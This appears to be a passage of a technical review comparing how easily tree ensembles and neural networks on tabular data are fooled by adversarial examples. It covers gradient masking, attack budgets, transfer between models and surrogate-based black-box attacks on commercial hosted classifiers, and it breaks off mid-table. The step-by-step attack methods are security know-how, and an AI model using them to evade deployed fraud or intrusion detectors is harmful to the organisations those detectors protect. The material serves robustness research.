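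Benchmarks that use only a gradient attack can't rank trees. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial fraud detection, uses CAPGD as its main white-box attack and includes XGBoost because it is common in production. It labels the XGBoost results under CAPGD as reference values for the unattacked model, not as estimates of robustness. A reader who missed the label would be comparing a network under attack with an unattacked tree ensemble. Rajhans and Khawarev similarly call XGBoost's high score under ZOO an artefact.

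### Networks whose gradients mislead

STG was the most robust model on all three datasets, but its lead may partly reflect a gradient that is hard for attacks to use. During training, STG learns gates that switch individual features on or off. On the web address dataset, its accuracy was 72.6% under the gradient attack CAPGD alone and 58.2% under the search attack MOEVA alone. MOEVA doesn't use the network's internals, so its greater success is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. Running the search for 1,000 generations instead of 100 lowered STG's accuracy under the full attack from 58.0% to 43.7%.

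Another warning sign appears on the loans. These are STG's accuracies under the full attack as the budget grows:

| L2 budget | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG on LCLD | 59.5% | 53.6% | 38.5% | 48.9% |

True robust accuracy can't increase as the budget grows, because every change that fits a budget of 1.0 also fits a budget of 5.0. At the largest budget, the attack must have missed evasions on at least 10% of the cases.

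STG's robustness may still be real. At a budget of 0.5, the gradient attack and the search reduced its accuracy on the loans to almost the same level, 55.5% and 55.4%, and a search ten times as long made no difference there. STG's gates may explain its robustness, since an attacker can't exploit a feature that the model ignores. But RLN also tends to become sparse and TabNet also selects features, and both collapsed on the loans. An exact search could show how much of STG's lead is real, but these studies ran only heuristic attacks.

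TabICL is a clearer example of a network that only seems robust. On the web address data, the gradient attack, CAPGD, lowered its accuracy from 96.7% to 82.9%, while the full attack, which adds a search, lowered it to 20.2%. Under CAPGD alone, TabICL would rank far above every other model in the study, but under the full attack it is about as fragile as XGBoost.

CTU is a dataset of network traffic that includes connections made by botnets, and it has 756 features and 360 rules. Simonetto and colleagues tested five neural networks on it, and the gradient attack CAPGD didn't reduce the accuracy of any of them. Although the networks are all differentiable, the attack probably failed because so many rules can block changes in the direction of the gradient. MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to 0.0% and VIME's from 95.1% to 40.8%. RLN's accuracy was still 94.0% after 100 generations of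 MOEVA, but it was 0.0% after 1,000. A gradient attack can therefore fail as badly on a network as on a tree, and its failure doesn't show that either model is safe.

### A large budget

If every feature runs from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move one feature by half its range or 25 features by a tenth each. The smallest change needed to evade the boosted trees that Chen and colleagues trained on handwritten digits averaged 0.182, well under half this budget. The data differ, but with a budget this large, most models' poor results are unsurprising.

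TabNet and STG performed better under a smaller attack budget. TabNet caught 29.4% of the dying patients at 0.25 and 5.3% at 0.5, while STG caught 81.4% of the phishing addresses at 0.25 and 58.0% at 0.5. At 1.0, STG caught only 16.1% of the addresses, almost the same as VIME, so its lead also depends on the budget.

Djilani and colleagues did not vary the budget for XGBoost or the forest, so their comparison doesn't show whether trees would do better or worse than networks at small budgets.

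### How the rules of the data change the ranking

Rules about valid inputs affect measured robustness in two ways. They rule out some changes, which can make a model harder to evade. They also make attacks that ignore them less effective, because those attacks waste computation on rows that could not exist.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared the five networks' accuracy under an attack that ignored the rules with their accuracy under an attack designed to respect them. For networks with ordinary training, the two accuracies were unrelated, so an engineer could not use the unconstrained test to choose a network that would do well in the realistic one. The paper also found that ignoring the rules makes models look more robust than they are.

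*TabularBench* covers only neural networks, so it doesn't show how the rules affect the ranking of trees against networks. But if the rules can change the ranking of five networks, a comparison of trees and networks under an unconstrained attack may not hold for real loan applications or network traffic. That includes comparisons based on the unconstrained attacks of Rajhans and Khawarev.

Strict rules can make a network look nearly invulnerable, as they may have done for the boosted trees in Zaro's exact tests. In *TabularBench*, five networks that detect malware from 24,222 features kept accuracies of 93% to 97% under CAA, a drop of at most two points. The attack altered feature values, not program files, and most of the features appear in every rule. The malware result is weaker evidence than Zaro's because CAA is a heuristic search and may have stopped too soon, as it did for RLN on the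 botnet data.

### Why other comparisons disagree

Some studies of fraud and intrusion detection found trees harder to evade than neural networks, some found them easier, and others found the two about equally hard. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which conditions each study kept the same for both models.

In *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), a program learned by trial and error which fraudulent card payments would get past a detector. On the same data, it got past neural networks more often than random forests, although the networks were better at detecting the original frauds. It was the strongest attack in the study against networks, but a simpler method called Mimicry sometimes did better against forests, so part of the forests' advantage may come from a weakness of the attack. The result is also not direct evidence about boosted trees, which can behave quite differently from forests,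 as the results on the loans and web addresses show.

*An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* (2025) found the opposite: XGBoost was more vulnerable than an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, to the same random noise. The researchers used noise because they couldn't run FGSM or PGD on XGBoost. The test is fair in the sense that noise doesn't favour either model's internals, but it measures resistance to accidental changes rather than to an attacker. The researchers' own attack, which uses a network trained to produce realistic artificial claims, succeeded 99% of the time against both models.

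A success rate near 100% can't rank models, because it doesn't show how far the attacker had to go. Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, ran into this problem with an attack that uses the predicted class and estimates of each feature's importance. The attack changes important features until the class flips, uses a binary search to return to the boundary, and then moves features back towards their original values one at a time. These are its success rates on two of the five datasets:

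| Model | Credit card approval | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| CatBoost | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| Random forest | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| TabPFN (foundation model) | 96.8% | 95.4% |
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned language model) | 97.6% | 95.5% |

The trees are slightly harder to evade on the credit data and slightly easier on the forest data, by at most about two points. Kazoom and colleagues report success rates and how many rounds the attack needed, but ranking the models would also require the average size of the attack's changes. *TabAttackBench* (2025) evaluates attacks on both their success and how imperceptible their changes are.

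The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of model. Kazoom and colleagues quote results that Akshay Agarwal and Nalini Ratha published in 2021 for a different black-box attack on the same credit card data. That attack evaded a single decision tree in 32% of cases, a deep neural network in 61% and a linear support vector machine in 86%. Kazoom and colleagues' own attack evaded a decision tree in 96% of cases. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Kazoom and colleagues trained their own tree and the two attacks may have made changes of different sizes. But the difference between the two attacks on a decision tree is more than 60 points, which is larger than the difference between any two models under the older attack.

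Some comparisons also use artificial records instead of slightly altered real ones. Basuki and Kurniasih (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection*, used a neural network to generate artificial attack traffic close to the boundary between classes. Without extra training data, a decision tree, a random forest, two simple neural networks and a TabTransformer all lost 100% of their performance on this traffic. After training on artificial traffic from the same kind of generator, all of them did better on the adversarial test than on the ordinary one. Neither result measures the distance to the boundary, because the generated records don't start from particular real records.

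Their test with small random noise does separate the models. With the extra training data, the TabTransformer's false trigger rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.9% at all noise levels, while the decision tree's reached 49%. The good results of boosted trees in the sensor-failure benchmark may not carry over to a single tree, which has no other trees to offset its error when noise pushes a feature across a threshold.

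## Transfer of adversarial examples in the 2016 digit experiments

Claims about how well adversarial examples transfer to and from trees often go back to *Transferability in Machine Learning*, in which Papernot and colleagues tested examples made for one type of model on other types. The results for the decision tree are hard to interpret because the attack on it changed the inputs much less than the attacks on the other models did.

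### Five types of model and a vote

All the models sorted MNIST images into the ten digits. Papernot and colleagues needed a separate way to attack each type:

| Model | How it classifies an image | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Four convolutional layers, then two layers of 100 ReLUs | FGSM |
| Logistic regression | One weighted sum per digit, turned into probabilities | FGSM |
| Linear SVM | One weighted sum per digit, trained to leave a wide margin | A step directly against the correct digit's weights |
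| Nearest neighbour | The label of the single closest training image | FGSM on a smoothed version |
| Decision tree | A single tree | A search for a leaf with another label |

The smoothed nearest-neighbour model averages the labels of all training images, weighted so that closer images count much more, so its output changes gradually and has a gradient.

Papernot and colleagues classed the SVM, the nearest-neighbour model and the tree as non-differentiable. But the linear SVM's scores are weighted sums, so its weights give an attacker a usable gradient. The tree was the only model they attacked without a gradient, real or smoothed.

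The sixth target combined the five models by vote and output the digit that most of them predicted. Papernot and colleagues made no adversarial examples against the vote itself.

### Attacking a tree through its leaves

Papernot and colleagues believed that their attack on decision trees was the first of its kind. It works on the structure of the tree:

1. Find the leaf that the image reaches.
2. Go up to the leaf's parent and look for a leaf with a different label on the parent's other branch.
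3. If there is none, go up another level and look again.
4. Change the image so that every comparison on the way to the new leaf comes out as required.

The path to a leaf involves few pixels, and each change only has to move a pixel past a threshold, so the attack leaves most of the image unchanged. However, it doesn't look for the smallest change. Suppose a tree predicts "2" if pixel A is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it checks pixel B and predicts "2" if B is below 0.3 and "6" if not. An image with A at 0.49 and B at 0.9 is classified as a "6". The attack starts with the neighbouring leaf and lowers B by just over 0.6, although raising A by 0.01 would also produce a "2". The distance between two leaves in the tree doesn't determine how much the image must change to move from one to the other. The exact method that Chen and colleagues later proposed for single trees avoids this problem by computing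 the change needed to reach every leaf.

### Transfer within one type of model

In the first experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained five copies of each type of model, each on different digits. They altered the 10,000 test images against each copy, with settings strong enough that the copy misclassified nearly all of them, and tested the other four on the altered images. The FGSM budget was 0.3.

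Transfer was strongest between logistic regressions, at more than 94%. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, illustrates why with two logistic regressions trained on different samples of 3s and 7s. They learn similar weights, so the same changes fool both.

Papernot and colleagues linked the resistance of the trees and nearest-neighbour models to non-differentiability. The SVMs also resisted transfer to some extent, which the researchers suggested could be due to the wide margins that training enforces. This result fits poorly with an explanation based on gradients, because the SVM is a linear model with a usable gradient and still resisted transfer better than logistic regression did.

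The attack used on trees may explain why adversarial examples transferred less well between them. It alters a few pixels just enough to change one tree's answer. A second tree, trained on different digit images, may test neighbouring pixels or use a slightly higher threshold, in which case the change has no effect on its answer. FGSM alters nearly every pixel, so its examples can transfer even if two models don't rely on the same pixels. Papernot and colleagues would have had to test trees and the other models with changes of the same size and kind to find out whether trees share fewer weaknesses.

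### The tree as a target for other models

In the second experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained one model of each type on all 50,000 training images and tested it on examples made against the different types. The FGSM budget was 0.25 this time. Depending on which type the examples were made against, the tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of them and the network between 0.82% and 38.27%, so even the tree's lowest error rate was higher than the network's highest. The nearest-neighbour model was also robust.

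Examples made against logistic regression were particularly effective. The tree misclassified 87.42% of them and the SVM 91.43%, so the SVM did even worse than the tree on this source. Every model except the network also misclassified these examples more often than those made against the network.

These results show that the tree's lack of a gradient does not make it resistant to attack. FGSM fails when applied directly to the tree, but when the attacker takes the gradient from a logistic regression instead, the tree misclassifies the resulting images seven times out of eight. Athalye and colleagues later listed a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one as a warning sign, and this is an extreme case.

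The vote misclassified up to 44.14% of the examples, and the highest rate again came from those crafted on logistic regression. Papernot and colleagues attributed this to the weakness of the individual models, which fits the results, since the SVM and the tree misclassified most of these examples. The vote probably did better than either because the network and the nearest-neighbour model usually both chose the right digit, while the models that were wrong didn't always choose the same wrong digit.

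Later surveys summarize these findings in a way that is easy to misread. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) lists linear models, SVMs, decision trees and "ensembles of models" as more vulnerable to transfer than networks. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, give a similar list and add that MNIST is small and not very challenging. A reader who works with boosted trees could easily take "ensembles" to mean tree ensembles, but the only ensemble in the study was the vote, and one of its five members was a tree. The study therefore doesn't show how often examples made on other models would fool boosted trees. Other researchers tested this later.

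### Changes of very different sizes

Papernot and colleagues tried to make the second experiment fair by matching the sizes of the changes. The changes made against the network, the logistic regression and the SVM had an average L1 norm of 11.5%. The attack on the tree has no setting for the size of its changes, which averaged only 1.05%.

A related paper with an overlapping team explains the percentages. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, count a change of 0.4 in every pixel as an L1 size of 0.4, so 100% would mean turning every pixel from black to white. With 784 pixels, 11.5% is equivalent to turning about 90 pixels from black to white, and 1.05% to turning about 8. (A full FGSM step of 0.25 would come to 25%. The actual figure is probably lower because a pixel that is already black can't get darker.)

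Weak transfer from the tree to other models is therefore no evidence that trees have weaknesses that other models don't share. If a linear target's weights all have a size of 0.1, a total change of 90 can shift its score by up to 9, while a total change of 8 can shift it by at most 0.8. The smaller change would usually fail even if it pushed every pixel in the right direction, and the attack on the tree doesn't choose directions for their effect on a linear model.

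One way to match the sizes would have been to shrink the perturbations from the other attacks. An FGSM budget of roughly 0.02 would have reduced the L1 norm to about 1%, although many of the examples might then have failed against their own source model. Without such a test, the results don't show whether examples made on trees transfer poorly because of the trees or because the changes are small.

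Strong transfer *to* the tree is hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that the changes were very large. In the exact measurements, the smallest L1 change that evaded boosted trees averaged 0.721 on the 2s and 6s. A change equivalent to 90 pixels is more than a hundred times as large. The exact measurements used an easier task and a different model, but a change of this size might fool a single tree even if its direction were arbitrary.

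Papernot and colleagues did not report a test with random noise of the same size. Goodfellow (2016), one of the three researchers, used the heading "Adversarial examples are not noise" in lecture slides, but a single tree may be unusually sensitive to noise. Suppose an image passes through ten comparisons, and a random change to every pixel has a 10% chance of reversing each one. The chance that at least one reverses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the image then lands in another leaf, often one with a different label. Basuki and Kurniasih's decision tree performed poorly under small random noise, which is consistent with this explanation.

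The published rates also count every altered image that the target gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong unaltered. The tree's 87.42% therefore includes its ordinary mistakes and errors that any large change would cause, as well as errors due to weaknesses it shares with logistic regression. Adding ±0.25 at random to every pixel and counting the tree's errors would have shown how much the direction of the change contributed. The figure is good evidence that a tree is easily fooled by large changes made on another model, but weaker evidence that trees and linear models go wrong for the same reasons. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* identifies the target's own vulnerability as one of two main factors in transfer, which fits the view that the tree itself is easily fooled.

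### Learning a surrogate from the target's labels

In the experiments so far, the attacker had plenty of labelled digits. Papernot and colleagues also considered an attacker who has only 100 images and can ask the target to label others. The attacker uses the answers to train a surrogate:

1. Ask the target to label the 100 images, and train a first surrogate on them.
2. Use the surrogate's gradient to move each image a small step, 0.1 per pixel, in a direction in which the surrogate's output for that label changes.
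3. Ask the target to label the new images, add them to the collection and train the surrogate again.
4. Repeat.

The steps concentrate the queries where the surrogate's output changes, which is where learning the target's boundary matters most. Papernot, Jha and colleagues had also tried querying the target with images of random noise, but their surrogates learned nothing useful from the outputs.

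The collection doubles each round, so it would reach 800 images after three rounds and 102,400 after ten. To limit the queries, Papernot and colleagues stopped extending the whole collection after three rounds and took a random sample of 400 images in each later round. Ten rounds then needed 3,600 queries. They also reversed the direction of the steps every three rounds, because after many steps in one direction, pixels reach black or white and the new images become less informative.

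The table shows the share of test digits to which the surrogate and target gave the same label. The last column gives the range over the same three versions of the method.

| Target | Network surrogate, basic method | With reversed steps | With reversed steps and sampling | Logistic-regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.0% | 89.3% | 82.9% | 65–69% |
| Logistic regression | 82.2% | 89.2% | 83.3% | 72–84% |
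| Linear SVM | 79.7% | 83.8% | 77.2% | 72–82% |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.8% | 85.7% | 82.5% | 71% |
| Decision tree | 62.8% | 61.1% | 48.6% | 34–42% |

The tree was much harder to copy than any other target. Reversing the steps improved the match for every other target but made it slightly worse for the tree. Papernot and colleagues thought this could be because the tree is non-differentiable. But the nearest-neighbour model's answers also jump from one label to another, and the network copied it about as well as it copied logistic regression.

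The method of collecting labels may be part of the problem. If a step of 0.1 in every pixel often sends an image to a different leaf, the tree will label many of the new images differently from the originals, although they look nearly the same. The surrogate then learns from labels that vary almost at random from one image to the next. The tree's sensitivity to small changes would therefore make it both easy to evade and hard to copy. A nearest-neighbour model is steadier, because a small step rarely changes which training image is closest. These studies did not test this explanation, but it fits the tree's poor results as a target.

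### How a poor copy can produce working attacks

An attacker can use a surrogate to find effective perturbations even if it often disagrees with the target. In one experiment, Papernot, Jha and colleagues attacked a network with 95% accuracy hosted by the company MetaMind. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and trained a surrogate on the target's labels over six rounds. The surrogate classified only 67% of test digits correctly, yet the target misclassified 78.7% of the FGSM examples made against it at a budget of 0.3. With a surrogate that started from 150 MNIST test images and reached 81% accuracy, the target's misclassification rate rose to 84.2%.

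FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so an attack can transfer even if the surrogate only roughly copies the target. For a linear target with 784 weights of size 0.1 and an FGSM budget of 0.3 per pixel, an attack with every sign right shifts the target's score by about 23.5. If only 60% of the signs are right, the correct changes outnumber the wrong ones by 20% of the pixels, and the score shifts by about 4.7. That can be enough to change the label, while at 50% the changes cancel out.

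Papernot, Jha and colleagues found this kind of agreement between their surrogates and a target network. They compared the signs of the surrogate's and target's gradients for 10,000 test digits and rejected the hypothesis that the signs were independent. The signs agreed most in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and agreement grew as they trained the surrogate for longer.

They also concluded that a surrogate's accuracy has no strong correlation with transfer, based on traffic-sign models in which a surrogate with 60% accuracy did as well as or better than two with 71%. But in their digit results, the correlation between accuracy and transfer is about 0.88 across nine surrogate designs, with accuracy ranging from 69% to 83% and transfer from 43% to 76%. The designs also differed in other respects, such as whether they had convolutional layers, so accuracy may not be the cause.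 *Defense Against the Dark Arts* also states that transfer improves as the surrogate learns the target's boundary more accurately, so a more accurate surrogate probably works better, although a poor one can still work.

A surrogate's 49–63% match with the tree's labels doesn't show how well an attack through it would work. Papernot, Jha and colleagues write that their attack generalises to "non-differentiable target oracles like decision trees", but for the tree they report only how often the labels matched, not how many adversarial examples fooled it. An attacker with labelled digits might not need a surrogate, because the logistic regression whose adversarial examples fooled the tree so often was trained on the true labels and never queried the tree.

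Attacking through a surrogate can also show when a defence merely hides the gradient. Papernot, Jha and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15, then attacked it with a budget of 0.3. The network misclassified 10% of the examples made directly against it and 39% of those made against a surrogate. When they trained it with a budget of 0.3 instead, the two rates fell to 0.9% and 1.3%. Training with the smaller budget mostly made the network's own gradient less useful to an attacker, while training with the larger one also protected it against examples made with a surrogate's gradient. An ordinarily trained decision tree is much more like the network trained with the smaller budget than the one trained with the larger.

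### The models hosted by Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues finally attacked two commercial services that trained a classifier automatically from uploaded data. They uploaded the MNIST training images to Amazon and Google, and both services returned models with an accuracy of about 92%. They then trained surrogates from the models' labels and made 10,000 FGSM examples with each, at a budget of 0.3. These are the shares that the hosted models misclassified:

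| Queries | Amazon, network surrogate | Amazon, logistic-regression surrogate | Google, network surrogate | Google, logistic-regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with reversed steps and sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The attacks needed few queries and no knowledge of the models, so keeping a model's internals secret is a weak defence. Adding adversarial examples to the training data didn't help either. The retrained Google model misclassified 94.2% of new adversarial examples when the surrogate was trained for three rounds, and all of them when it was trained for six.

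Neither the attack on Amazon's model nor the one on Google's provides evidence about a model known to be a tree, let alone a boosted ensemble. Amazon's documentation showed that its model was a logistic regression, the type most vulnerable to adversarial examples crafted on another model of the same type. Google never disclosed its model type, and Papernot and colleagues suspected a shallow model but couldn't check. The results are still often cited as proof that transfer works whatever the target's structure, and the study's abstract makes that claim.

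## Transfer to and from boosted trees, and why models share errors

The 2016 digit experiments included no boosted trees, but Djilani and colleagues tested transfer to and from them. They took the loans, web addresses and patient records they had altered to fool each of their nine models and ran them through the other eight. Their table gives the percentage of positive cases that each model still classified as positive, so a low figure means strong transfer. The L2 budget was again 0.5.

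### Boosted trees as the target

These are the percentages of positive cases that XGBoost caught:

| Model the examples were made against | LCLD (loans) | URL (phishing) | WIDS (patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered rows) | 67.9 | 97.4 | 80.4 |
| XGBoost itself | 10.3 | 16.3 | 35.7 |
| Random forest | 42.1 | 63.0 | 72.3 |
| RLN (network) | 11.8 | 57.0 | 70.7 |
| STG (network) | 58.5 | 77.4 | 73.2 |
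| TabNet (network) | 24.2 | 77.9 | 67.4 |
| TabTransformer (network) | 29.1 | 46.6 | 60.8 |
| VIME (network) | 10.2 | 72.9 | 66.5 |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 32.7 | 53.1 | 57.3 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 36.8 | 61.3 | 56.7 |

On the loan data, examples made on VIME evaded XGBoost as often as a direct attack did, and those made on RLN were nearly as effective. An attacker could therefore use a network's gradient to evade boosted trees without querying them. The random forest did even worse, with examples made on RLN cutting its accuracy to 7.8%, compared with 27.5% under direct attack.

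Transfer was much weaker on the other two datasets, where no source was nearly as effective as a direct attack. The best source changed from one dataset to the next. VIME was the strongest of the eight sources against XGBoost on the loans but sixth on the web addresses. The random forest, the only other tree ensemble, was seventh on the loans and the patients and fifth on the web addresses, so its similar structure gave it no advantage as a source.

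The examples made on TabNet are evidence that XGBoost does not fail under every change this large. On the phishing data, they cut TabNet's own accuracy from 93.4% to 9.1% but left XGBoost's at 77.9%. The direction of the change clearly matters, and a test with random changes of the same size would show how much.

Some of the high figures reflect a failed attack on the source rather than poor transfer. On the patient data, examples made on RLN lowered XGBoost's accuracy by only 9.7 points, but they lowered RLN's own accuracy by only 16.6. The usual measure of transfer is the fooling rate, which counts only examples that fooled the source (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*). Djilani and colleagues also count the rows on which the source attack failed, so RLN and STG are better sources on the patient data than they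 appear. TabNet is a poor source, because its examples lowered its own accuracy by 74.2 points but XGBoost's by only 13.0.

The attacker in these tests also had a major advantage, because the source models were trained on the target's training data or a sample of it. A separate test on TabPFNv2 suggests how much this can matter. On the loans, examples made on a copy with the same 10,000 labelled rows cut its accuracy to 9.2%. Examples made on a copy with a different 10,000 rows from the same training set cut it to 32.6%, and those made with a tenth of the original rows cut it to 46.0%. Examples made on VIME cut it to 9.9%, so a completely different network was a better source than a copy of the target with different data.

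### Boosted trees as the source

Transfer was usually weaker in the opposite direction. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after Djilani and colleagues gave it the examples made on XGBoost.

| Target | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6 → 39.2 | 95.9 → 78.8 | 49.3 → 33.6 |
| RLN | 68.1 → 30.3 | 94.4 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 76.4 |
| STG | 66.0 → 63.8 | 93.3 → 89.3 | 77.6 → 76.8 |
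| TabNet | 67.5 → 37.0 | 93.4 → 72.8 | 79.7 → 54.7 |
| TabTransformer | 70.2 → 51.1 | 93.6 → 75.9 | 75.5 → 73.0 |
| VIME | 67.1 → 50.7 | 92.5 → 88.5 | 72.3 → 70.1 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.6 → 28.8 | 97.0 → 62.5 | 70.5 → 50.4 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 29.7 | 96.7 → 63.5 | 75.5 → 58.8 |

On average, the five ordinary networks lost 21 points on the loans, 12 on the web addresses and 6 on the patients to examples made on XGBoost. XGBoost lost 41, 31 and 13 points to examples made on the networks. The gap is widest for VIME on the loans, where XGBoost lost 57.7 points to examples made on VIME, and VIME lost 16.4 to examples made on XGBoost. TabNet is the exception. On the patients, it lost 25.0 points to examples made on XGBoost, about twice what XGBoost lost to examples made on TabNet.

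Transfer between XGBoost and the two foundation models was almost equally strong in both directions. On the patient data, XGBoost's examples lowered TabPFNv2's performance by 20.1 points, and TabPFNv2's examples lowered XGBoost's by 23.1. On the web address data, XGBoost was the strongest source of examples against TabPFNv2, just ahead of RLN. The foundation models are differentiable and XGBoost isn't, so two models can share errors in both directions even when one has no gradient.

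Part of the asymmetry arises because some targets are harder to evade than others. RLN lost only 16.6 points of accuracy on the patient data under direct attack, so examples made on XGBoost were unlikely to lower its accuracy much. Gu and colleagues allow for this by dividing a transferred attack's effect on the target's loss by that of a direct attack. Applying the same correction to accuracy does not remove the asymmetry. On the patient data, XGBoost's examples had 7% of the effect of a direct attack on RLN, while RLN's had 22% of the effect of a direct attack on XGBoost. On the loan data, XGBoost's examples had 26% of the effect of a direct attack on VIME, while VIME's had 100% of the effect of a direct attack on XGBoost.

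### A difference between the attacks

The attack on the networks began with CAPGD, which raises the loss without trying to keep changes small. The attack on XGBoost used only MOEVA, which favours small changes. The changes in the examples made on trees may therefore be smaller, as they were in the 2016 study, and examples with small changes are less likely to transfer.

Several results fit this explanation. On the loans, CAPGD found nearly all the examples that evaded RLN and VIME, the two models whose examples transferred best to XGBoost. On the web addresses, CAPGD had little success against TabICL, so MOEVA made most of the examples that evaded it, as it did for XGBoost. Transfer between TabICL and XGBoost was nearly symmetrical. Examples made against TabICL lowered XGBoost's performance by 36.1 points, and those made against XGBoost lowered TabICL's by 33.2.

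But CAPGD also found most of the evasions of TabNet on the patient and web address data, and those examples transferred poorly to XGBoost, so the type of attack can't explain all of the asymmetry. Running MOEVA alone on every model and comparing examples of equal size would show how much of it is due to the trees.

### Stopping just past a threshold

A tree ensemble's output changes only when a feature crosses a split threshold, and moving the feature further has no effect until it crosses another. An adversarial example that stops just past the thresholds can therefore be misclassified by the trees while barely changing the output of a smooth model.

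To evade the earlier ensemble of 100 decision stumps on input A, an attacker lowers by 0.011 each 11 of the 15 features that are just above their thresholds. Suppose lowering these features also reduces the score of the linear model from the same comparison, which has 100 weights of size 10 and the same starting score of 20. The attack reduces the linear model's score by 11 × 0.011 × 10 = 1.21, to about 18.8, so its class doesn't change.

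An attack on the linear model needs a larger perturbation. An FGSM step of 0.021 on every feature reduces its score by 21, to −1. The same step moves all 15 close features across their thresholds, so the stumps' score falls by 30, to −10. Attacks therefore transfer from the linear model to the stumps but not the other way, even though moving the features in the same directions lowers both scores.

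Djilani and colleagues' transfer results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly, because their experiments don't vary how far past the thresholds the examples lie. A direct test would take examples made on XGBoost, continue each change in the same direction up to the full budget, and check whether the examples then fool more networks. Gu and colleagues describe similar methods that attackers already use on networks, which require an example to work after the image is randomly resized or shifted. This keeps the example from depending too closely on the surrogate. For trees, adding small random changes could push examples further past the thresholds.

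### Shared boundaries and shared features

Researchers have proposed several reasons why different models make the same errors. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues argue that models trained for the same task often have decision boundaries that lie close together, so a change that crosses one is likely to cross the other. Suppose one model's boundary is 0.05 away from an input in some direction and another's is 0.07 away. A change of 0.06 in that direction evades only the first model, but a change of 0.08 evades both. Adversarial examples with small changes should therefore transfer more easily from models that are hard to evade to models that are easy to evade than the other way around.

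STG's results on the loans fit this prediction. STG was the hardest model to evade, and the attack on it lowered its accuracy by only 13.4 points. The same examples lowered the accuracy of XGBoost, the random forest and the other four networks by 9 to 11 points each, so most of the effect transferred. No examples made on another model lowered STG's accuracy below 59.8%. This makes it less likely that STG only seemed robust because its gradient misled the attacker, since examples made on other models don't rely on that gradient.

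In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues propose that boundaries are close because models learn patterns that predict the label but that small changes can reverse. They altered images to fool one network, labelled them with the wrong classes it now predicted, and trained a new network on them. The new network did well on ordinary images, which means the alterations contained useful information about the classes. The same changes will fool two models that learn the same fragile patterns, even if one or both have no gradient.

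The differences between datasets fit this theory. On the loans, examples made on RLN or VIME fooled every model except STG, possibly because most of the models relied on the same fragile features. STG's gates may have switched those features off. On the web addresses, examples made on RLN or TabTransformer reduced the other model's accuracy and TabICL's to between 14% and 18%, but VIME still caught more than 86% of cases. VIME may rely on different features there. This remains a guess because the transfer figures don't include which features each attack changed. Comparing those features with the ones each target relies on would test it.

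*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* emphasises the target's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. Vulnerability fits the patient results well, since TabNet was the easiest of the five networks to evade directly and also lost the most to examples made on XGBoost. It fits the loan results poorly because VIME lost 64.3 points under direct attack but only 16.4 to XGBoost's examples. The idea that simpler, smoother surrogates produce examples that transfer better could explain why trees, whose outputs change in steps, were poor sources against most networks, but not why they did so well against the foundation models.

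Gradient alignment, another factor in that analysis, measures how closely the source model's gradient matches the target's in direction. It can't apply literally to XGBoost, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Yet examples made on VIME were as effective against XGBoost as a direct attack, so larger changes must affect the two models similarly. Smoothing the trees' splits, as Castiglione and colleagues did, would make that similarity measurable.

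### Loan decisions that changed in both models

A small study of credit decisions also found strong transfer from a network to a tree ensemble. Moore, Hammerla and Watkins (2019), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples*, used adversarial examples to tell loan applicants what would have changed the decision. Their method, CADEX, follows the network's gradient but changes only a limited number of features, such as five, and stops as soon as the network's decision changes. It can produce up to ten examples per applicant by trying different sets of features.

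Moore and colleagues trained a network with 15 hidden units and a random forest with 100 trees on data about German loan applicants. They considered only applicants on whom the two models agreed, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. On average, 86.1% of the examples made using the network also changed the forest's decision. For 95.2% of applicants, at least one example changed the forest's decision.

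CADEX limits how many features change but not how much each one changes, and some of the changes are large. In one example, an applicant with an overdrawn checking account becomes one with no checking account. That change may justify a different prediction from any model, so the forest's new prediction isn't necessarily an error. The result is good evidence that the two models learned similar rules, but weaker evidence that they share errors under small changes.

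### Networks trained to count mistakes

The main evidence against easy transfer to non-differentiable models comes from *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models* (Xue, Xie and Roshan, 2020). The paper studies models trained on 0–1 loss, which is the number of training examples the model gets wrong. Ordinary losses also measure how wrong each answer is, which gives them a useful gradient. The number of mistakes usually stays the same when a weight changes slightly, so Xue and colleagues trained by trial and error, changing one weight at a time and keeping the changes that most reduced the number of mistakes.

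The study compared a linear 0–1 model with a linear SVM, and a 0–1 network with an ordinary one. Both networks had 20 hidden units. Each hidden unit in the 0–1 network outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether a weighted sum of the pixels exceeds a threshold, so it acts like a decision stump that uses all the features at once.

The table gives accuracies on two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs at an L∞ budget of 0.0625, or 16 of the 255 brightness steps.

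| Examples made against | Linear SVM | Linear 0–1 model | Ordinary network | 0–1 network |
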